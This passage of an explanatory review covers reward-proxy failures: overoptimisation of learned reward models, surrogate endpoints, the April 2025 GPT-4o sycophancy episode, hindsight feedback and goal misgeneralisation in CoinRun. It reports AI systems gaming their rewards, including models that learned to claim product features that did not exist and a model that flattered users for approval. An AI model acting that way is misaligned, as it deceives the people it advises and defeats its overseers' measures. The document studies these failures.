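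Fluri, Lang and colleagues, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), prove that however small an average error developers require, a reward model can meet the requirement on some data distributions and still lead to a policy with large regret. A penalty for leaving the base policy doesn't remove the problem. The paper also proves that if the data cover every possible behaviour, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but the rarer a behaviour is in the data, the smaller the error must be. In the example, a false reassurance scores below an ordinary reply only if the reward model overrates it by less than 1, and an average error below 0.001 would guarantee that.

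The change can be slow at first and then fast. With the previous section's formula for optimisation pressure *λ*, false reassurances make up 0.1% of replies at *λ* = 0, 5% at *λ* = 4 and 75% at *λ* = 8. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper without experimental results, derives the general rate. As *λ* increases, the share of any group of outputs grows at a relative rate equal to the group's average score minus the overall average. A group that the proxy overrates therefore keeps growing as long as its average score is above the overall average.

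A proxy's average error weights each mistake by how common the output is before optimisation, but the mistake's effect depends on how common the output becomes afterwards. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that prediction error on the base policy's outputs doesn't match the purpose of a reward model, because optimisation reweights those outputs exponentially.

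### Why performance can rise and then fall

Optimising a proxy with no random error can also help at first and then do harm. The previous section described a policy by how often it leads to each state and action, and a reward function as a direction in the space of those frequencies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this description to explain why the harm tends to come late.

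The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then moves along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

Suppose the true objective is to go north and the proxy is to go north-east. A walker who follows the proxy gains 0.71 miles of northward distance for each mile walked. Then she reaches a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. She can only get farther north-east by following the fence east-south-east. Each mile along it takes her 0.38 miles farther north-east but also 0.38 miles back south, so she would have done better on the true objective by stopping when she reached the fence.

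Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for people who don't know the true direction but are confident that it lies within an angle *θ* of the proxy's. A step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction could be as much as *φ* + *θ* from the true direction, so it could do harm if *φ* + *θ* is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos *φ* < sin *θ*. Cos *φ* is the proxy gained per unit of distance (on a scale where a step straight in the proxy's direction gains 1), so the rule is to stop when this gain falls below sin *θ*. With *θ* = 45°, the threshold is 0.71. The walker gains 1 per mile before the fence and 0.38 along it, so under this rule she stops when she reaches the fence. On a steepest route the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, which is why harmful steps become more likely as optimisation continues.

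They tested the theory in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, pairing each random true reward with proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of cases, optimising the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. That figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as further optimisation could lower any possible true reward within the angle. It also needs a reliable limit on the angle and an estimate of how often the agent visits each state, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. For someone who can occasionally check the true objective, the rule may be more useful as a signal of when to check than as a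 reason to stop.

### How reward models behave under pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Paying people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

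They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, which gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

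Here *α* describes the initial gain, and *β* describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Each method has its own values of both. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

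Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same result, so the same KL limit can allow very different amounts of optimisation. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although this may have depended on the training settings.

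Independent normal errors can't fully explain the falling gold score, because with such errors the true value always rises with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the true value, since the reward models they tested had light tails. The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements.

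### The 2026 revision

The 2022 curves don't include a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *N* comparisons and a KL limit of *K*, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *N*, *K*)

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Optimising further is worthwhile only up to a KL divergence of about ln *N*.

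Their model assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation *σ*, and that someone chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. The KL part of the limit is *σ*√(2*K*), the most that any policy within KL distance *K* can gain from normal rewards. The data part follows because *N* comparisons involve at most 2*N* answers. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so the policy's expected reward can't exceed that of the best of those 2*N*, and the best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38%, from about 3.9*σ* to 5.4*σ*. The limit is lower if only some of the answers are relevant to each prompt, which the model also allows for.

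Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold scores. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and optimised against them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *N*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, one based on ln *N* explained 99.0%, and one based on *N* explained only 57%. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln *N* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. √(ln *N*) fitted the larger proxies better. These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

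The independence assumption is also severe, because comparing two answers then provides no information about any other answer. People train reward models because they generalise to new answers, so the theory may understate what a small amount of well-chosen data can do. The theory also gives an upper limit on the achievable gain but doesn't predict how far the true value falls after the peak. The experiments involved no human judges, and they only selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy.

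### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks, using a deliberately crude proxy as the reward. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and length, weighted 1, 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Training included a KL penalty.

Over about 15,000 scored outputs, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed close to zero. On 320 separate questions, the results before and after training were:

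| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward stays nearly flat despite a large change in the model's behaviour because of how it weights right and wrong answers. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for an average of about 0.03. The true reward therefore barely distinguishes a model that answers at close to chance from one that hardly answers at all, whereas accuracy over all questions falls from 50% to 7.2%.

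Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under their assumptions, never answering is an optimal policy for a proxy of this kind. But the missing answers in their experiment may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and outputs were limited to 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), while the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. Most outputs reached the limit and were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned preference for not committing, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help. The higher accuracy among the answers the model did give is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller set of questions it got just one of five right.

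This proxy leaves out correctness entirely, so the experiment is closer to a case of omitted features than to one of random error. It still shows that a KL penalty doesn't prevent that kind of failure, at least at the strength used.

### Training, selection and prompts

People can optimise a language model by training it, choosing among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods with an exact calculation on five possible outputs, without running a language model.

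| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. "Training" can move probability freely between outputs, using the formula e^(*λ* × score) with *λ* up to 20. "Selection" is best-of-*n* with *n* up to 4,096. The "prompt" can shift probability only a limited amount, in either direction along a fixed ordering of the outputs from a to e. Before optimisation, the expected true value is 0.31.

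| Method | Proxy A, highest true value | Proxy A, at full pressure | Proxy B, at full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, selection works best when it chooses from eight outputs. Larger samples do worse because the rare output e is more likely to appear and win. The prompt is safer here only because its limits keep it from concentrating on e. With proxy B, the error is already common, so even the restricted prompt can exploit it. The most dangerous method therefore depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. The full-pressure figures also depend on where Wahi set each limit, and real prompts don't follow a formula like this one.

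Wahi also describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

### How far the gap can grow

A KL limit does give some protection if the proxy's error has a limited range. Call the error on an output *e*, the proxy score minus the true value, and suppose that it always lies in an interval of width *W*. The gap for a policy is its average error. When the policy changes from *π*₀ to *π*, the gap changes by the sum, over all outputs, of

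(*π* − *π*₀) × *e*

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the midpoint of the interval from every *e* leaves this sum unchanged. After that, no error is larger than *W*/2 in either direction. The change in the gap is therefore at most *W* times half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. That half-sum is the total variation distance, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(KL/2). So

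change in the gap ≤ *W* × √(KL/2)

The same limit applies to training, selection and prompts, as long as someone controls the KL divergence itself. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't control it, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour completely.

When *W* is 1, this bound guarantees that the gap grows by no more than 0.1 only if the KL divergence is at most 0.02. That is very strict, since even choosing the better of two answers can produce a divergence of 0.19. The bound is also often loose. For proxy A, *W* is 1 and choosing the best of eight answers produces a KL divergence of at most 1.2, so the bound allows the gap to grow by up to 0.78, but the gap actually grows by about 0.10. Above a KL divergence of 2, which choosing the best of about 20 answers can reach, the bound exceeds *W* and provides no new information, because an average error can't change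 by more than *W* anyway. If the error is heavy-tailed, *W* is infinite and there is no bound, which is consistent with the result of Kwa and colleagues.

A larger KL divergence also doesn't always mean a larger gap. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1, so the gap starts at 0.33. Putting most of the probability on the first output produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and shrinks the gap to 0.15, while moving a little probability from the third output to the second produces a KL divergence of only 0.013 but widens the gap to 0.40.

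## Why do short-run signals misstate long-run consequences?

Many consequences arrive long after people have to judge an agent. A patient may relapse two years after therapy ends, and a customer may discover a month after buying a television that it lacks the feature she wanted. People therefore rely on surrogates, which are early measurements, such as a symptom, a click or a rating, that stand in for later outcomes. Surrogates often work, but no amount of data would eliminate some of their failures.

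### Reward and value

A state's reward measures only how good it is to be in that state now, while its value also includes the rewards expected later, as with the planning agents earlier. For someone with toothache, being in the dentist's chair has a low reward but a high value.

People choose things both for their own sake and for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

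The standard method of fitting a reward model to choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. If these add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, a person prefers the first clip with probability *σ*(*R*₁ − *R*₂), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). But someone may prefer a clip that ends with a robot holding a key because of the door it can open next. Marklund and colleagues therefore add the value of the state in which each clip ends:

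*σ*((*R*₁ + *V*₁) − (*R*₂ + *V*₂))

Suppose people choose in this way, and each pair of clips shows two different steps from the same starting state. The reward for the starting state cancels, leaving only the difference in value, which the standard method wrongly treats as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

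### An agent that never closes the sale

Even a small amount of value in the mixture can ruin the result. Marklund and colleagues show this with three abstract states, which we can picture as the working days of an agent that sells houses. A day of waiting earns 0, and with probability *ε* a buyer appears and the agent can start negotiating the next day. A day of negotiating costs 1. The agent can then negotiate for another day or close the sale, which earns *M* and sends it back to waiting.

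If *M* = 20 and *ε* = 1/100, an agent that closes every sale waits 100 days on average, negotiates for one day and closes on the next. It earns 19 every 102 days, the best possible result. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it scores each day of negotiating as +1 instead of −1.

| Policy | Proxy reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Close every sale | 21/102 ≈ 0.21 | 19/102 ≈ 0.19 |
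| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate for ever | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy finds one buyer and negotiates for ever, which is the worst possible policy. The proxy rewards a sale 20 times as much as a day of negotiating, but the agent can negotiate every day and can make a sale only once in 102 days.

A fairly small confusion of reward and value would produce a reward of +1 for negotiating. Reaching the negotiating stage saves an average of 100 days of waiting, and each day is worth about 0.186 to an agent that closes every sale, so negotiating has a value 18.6 higher than waiting. A mixture of 90% reward and 10% value gives negotiating about +1, and just over 6% value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, traps it if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough.

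The trap disappears, and the agent goes back to closing sales, if the proxy's reward for negotiating is below about 0.2 or if buyers appear more often than once in 19 days. If each buyer left after a week of talks, the agent would negotiate for the whole week and then close, and its true reward would fall only from 0.19 to 0.12 a day. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily return to a state with a high value but a below-average reward.

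An agent that looked only one step ahead would also avoid the trap, since a sale scores higher than another day of talks even on a proxy that consists entirely of value. Another remedy, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, is to reward the agent for making progress rather than for being in a given state. The designers could give the house seller 1 point for starting to negotiate and take the point back when it stops. These points add up to zero over any full cycle, so they don't change the ranking of policies. In a 1998 study that lacked this safeguard, an agent steering a bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal instead of reaching it. The remedy suits bonuses that designers write by hand, but it's harder to apply to a learned reward model because nobody knows how much of each reward is value.

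There is some evidence that learned rewards cause this problem in practice. In a 2018 experiment on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system trained on choices between therapists' transcripts might keep prompting one-minute efforts, because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward. A provider would probably notice and fix that fault, but there may be others like it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings. The theorem therefore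 shows how sensitive an agent can be to this error, but not how often the error matters.

### When changing the sign does not change the outcome

Negotiating leads to sales if the agent then closes them. A surrogate can also predict an outcome well without causing it, in which case improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by that measure. In the trial, 755 patients received flecainide or encainide and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten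 months, Journal Watch reports, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died from this cause, compared with 16 on the placebo.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this history to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes.

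Suppose, to simplify, that half of all patients have badly damaged hearts. The damage causes many extra beats and a 10% death rate, while the other patients have few extra beats and a 2% death rate. The extra beats themselves are harmless. If a drug removes them and does nothing else, every patient will look low-risk, and an analyst relying on the old data will predict a 2% death rate. The actual rate will still be 6%. If the drug also kills 3% of patients in some other way, the rate will rise to 9%, even though the surrogate, the number of extra beats, looks normal in every patient. Studying more untreated patients would give more precise estimates of the 10% and 2% rates, but it wouldn't correct the prediction.

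In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that a surrogate should meet. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the main one is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. In symbols,

*λ*(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*)

where *λ* is the death rate at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment group. Once we know how many extra beats a patient has, learning whether she took the drug should tell us nothing more about her risk. The drug that only removes extra beats fails this test, because patients with few beats die at a rate of 6% if they took it and 2% if they didn't.

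A surrogate can pass this test even if it doesn't cause the outcome. Suppose another drug repairs the damaged hearts, which removes both the extra beats and the extra deaths. Patients with few beats then have a 2% death rate in both groups, so the surrogate passes, although the beats still cause no deaths. Using it to approve the beat-removing drug would repeat the original mistake. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Checking the criteria also requires data on deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in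 practice".

Even a finding about the real outcome may not apply to patients unlike those studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the trial's result from recent heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data.

### The surrogate index

Companies and governments often have many early measurements but no time to wait for the long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining the measurements into a surrogate index, a prediction of that outcome. An analyst fits the prediction to historical data, applies it to everyone in a new experiment, and compares the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

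Suppose a streaming service knows from past customers that 80% of those who watch often in their first two weeks still subscribe a year later, compared with 50% of the rest. In a two-week experiment, a new feature raises the share of frequent watchers from 40% to 45%. The index, which is the predicted share still subscribing after a year, rises from 62% to 63.5%, so the feature's estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points.

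*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this calculation:

- The experiment assigns the feature fairly, as a random draw does.
- Among customers with the same early behaviour and background, having the feature makes no difference to who stays.
- Early behaviour predicts staying equally well in the historical data and in the experiment.

Random assignment ensures only the first assumption. People with a lot of free time probably watch more and also stay longer, whatever the service does. If half of the 30-point gap between frequent watchers and the rest comes from free time, the feature's true effect is only 0.75 points. The second assumption then fails because the feature turns some busy people into frequent watchers. Frequent watchers with the feature are therefore busier, on average, than those without it, and less likely to stay.

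Adding more early measurements makes it more plausible that the index captures everything the feature does, but hidden common causes may remain. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring these causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and that engagement could even rise while retention falls.

In tests, the index has done better than these worries might suggest. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared it with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting rules based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) applied the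 index to experiments at Netflix and concluded that running more short tests was probably worth the loss of reliability.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, gives a more mixed picture. It reports that in the Netflix experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months 95% of the time. But much of that success needs no elaborate index, since the experts found it hard to improve on measuring the desired outcome early, for example by using this week's active users to predict the number in six months. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, an internet radio service, statistical methods that relied on non-experimental data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts preferred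 to use past experiments to learn how early effects relate to later ones, but few platforms have run enough long experiments.

An index can also look more certain than it is. A prediction varies less from person to person than the real outcome does, so its margins of error are narrow. Those margins cover chance variation but not the possibility that the assumptions are false.

### Clicks now and visits later

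Most of the experts at the workshop thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find one experiment with a statistically significant effect in one direction that later became significant in the other. The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues collected come mainly from pricing, from games that charge players too aggressively, and from changes to the quality of content. These four concern quality:

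| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group | Views of posts were up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
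| Bing made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

Counting searches would have made a worse version of Bing look better at first, because people search again when their first attempt fails. Engagement metrics like this one measure whether people paid attention but not whether it was worth their time, which becomes clear only when they decide whether to return.

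The experts were generally optimistic, but they mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, so the experiments that run long tend to leave out extreme cases. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

A surrogate that works for ordinary product changes may also fail once people try to raise it directly. One participant described a platform on which engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 engagement. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a causal failure.

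The "long-term" outcome in most of these studies is whether people keep using the service, which is itself a proxy. A surrogate could perfectly predict continued use even for an app that its users wish they could quit. Finding out whether users are glad they stayed requires asking them or measuring how they are doing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of language models also use immediate reactions, both to test models and as a training reward. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

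OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

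Two changes that are harmless separately can together make a metric favour flattery over candour. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 10%, the candid reply wins by 0.67 to 0.63. If a second change moves another 10% of the weight to signals that favour agreement to the same degree, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The order reverses when the combined weight passes one sixth, so a team that tested each change separately, at 10%, would miss the reversal.

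OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it largely missed the same things as the new reward signal. None of the checks tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

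This is the company's own account, and it includes no measurements separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. But it shows fairly clearly that a trial based on immediate approval can't be relied on to detect a model that has learned to seek that approval.

### Feedback after the consequences

A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. A shop assistant who falsely promises that a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating at the time. The customer's forecast is wrong, and training on such ratings rewards the agent for making it wrong, whereas in the house-selling example people's forecasts are correct and the learning method misinterprets them.

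Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether it helps to collect the rating later. They trained small language models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature. Only the advising model could see a table of three products and their features. A larger model played the customer, chose a product or none, and picked which of two conversations it preferred. It made this comparison either right after the decision or, in the version called hindsight simulation, after learning how the purchase had turned out.

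Liang and colleagues defined true utility as −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. With these values, buying the cheapest product that might be suitable is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to have the feature.

When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction kept rising while their true utility fell below zero. The model had learned to claim features that products didn't have. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and utility rose together.

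They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half of whom used each version:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would see almost no difference between the two models, with the worse one slightly ahead. That rating did not correlate significantly with true utility for the model trained on immediate feedback, but it did for the other model.

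The outcomes in training were simulated, but Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator doesn't use the conversation to determine outcomes, so the model isn't rewarded for distorting the customer's expectations by lying about a product. The simulator's mistakes can still cause harm, though. If it overrated expensive televisions, for example, a model could learn to steer customers towards them.

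Shopping for a required feature is also an easy case, because one fact settles whether the advice was good and people can learn it in the same session. A language model gave the feedback during training, and people judged only the finished systems. The improvement on a separate test of sycophancy was small. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 (lower is better), compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Advice about whether to leave a job or a marriage has such consequences, and to predict them, a simulator would need much of the knowledge that the person rating the advice lacks.

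## What does an agent learn to pursue when the metric cannot tell two goals apart?

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its metric scores every outcome correctly, including those that arrive late. Training changes an agent only through the cases it meets, so if two goals earn the same score in all of those cases, the score doesn't favour learning one over the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from a wrongly stated goal. The delivery robot that blocked a fire exit had a faulty reward function, so it would have kept its high score however often it blocked the exit. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is right and the agent does well in training, but it competently pursues something else in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points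 out that an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly once the situation changes, whereas one that exploits a faulty metric scores well on it.

A faulty metric and a wrongly learned goal can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and some researchers treat them as nearly the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. But the difference matters for repairs, because a faulty metric needs a new rule, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct metric needs different training cases.

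### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

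In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that chose at random among three rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the path of anything heading right. The trained agent's 3.6-point lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from pursuing the coin.

We can work out how much weight the training score gave to the difference between "reach the coin" and "go right". Suppose a coin-seeker always gets the coin, and a right-runner gets it in 55% of the levels where it has moved. If a share *q* of training levels have moved coins, the coin-seeker's average score is higher by

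10 × *q* × 0.45 = 4.5*q* points

When *q* is zero, the difference is zero, no matter how many more levels of the same kind are added. The reward function would have fully counted the distinction if it had appeared in any level.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents ignored it far less often, and more variation helped further. By the formula above, 2% is worth only 0.09 points out of 10. That was enough to change the agents' behavior in this game, probably because coins are easy to see and the agents trained for a long time.

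### Which variation helps

Small changes in the goal's position can help much less than a few large ones. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is likely because an agent that heads for the corner still gets close to the cheese, so it scores almost as well as one that seeks the cheese itself.

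When two goals earn the same score, which one an agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, although the training reward favoured neither. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that the agent achieves more often.

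Training can also contain the necessary information and still fail to teach the right goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent earned points for apples but not for the shields that protected it from the monsters. In training, each game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. Valuing shields too highly had lowered its score only slightly while monsters were around. Training on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, corrected the problem.

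Competence makes these failures worse. In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner who knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and losing points, although it could observe its losses. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, much better than skilfully following the wrong partner.

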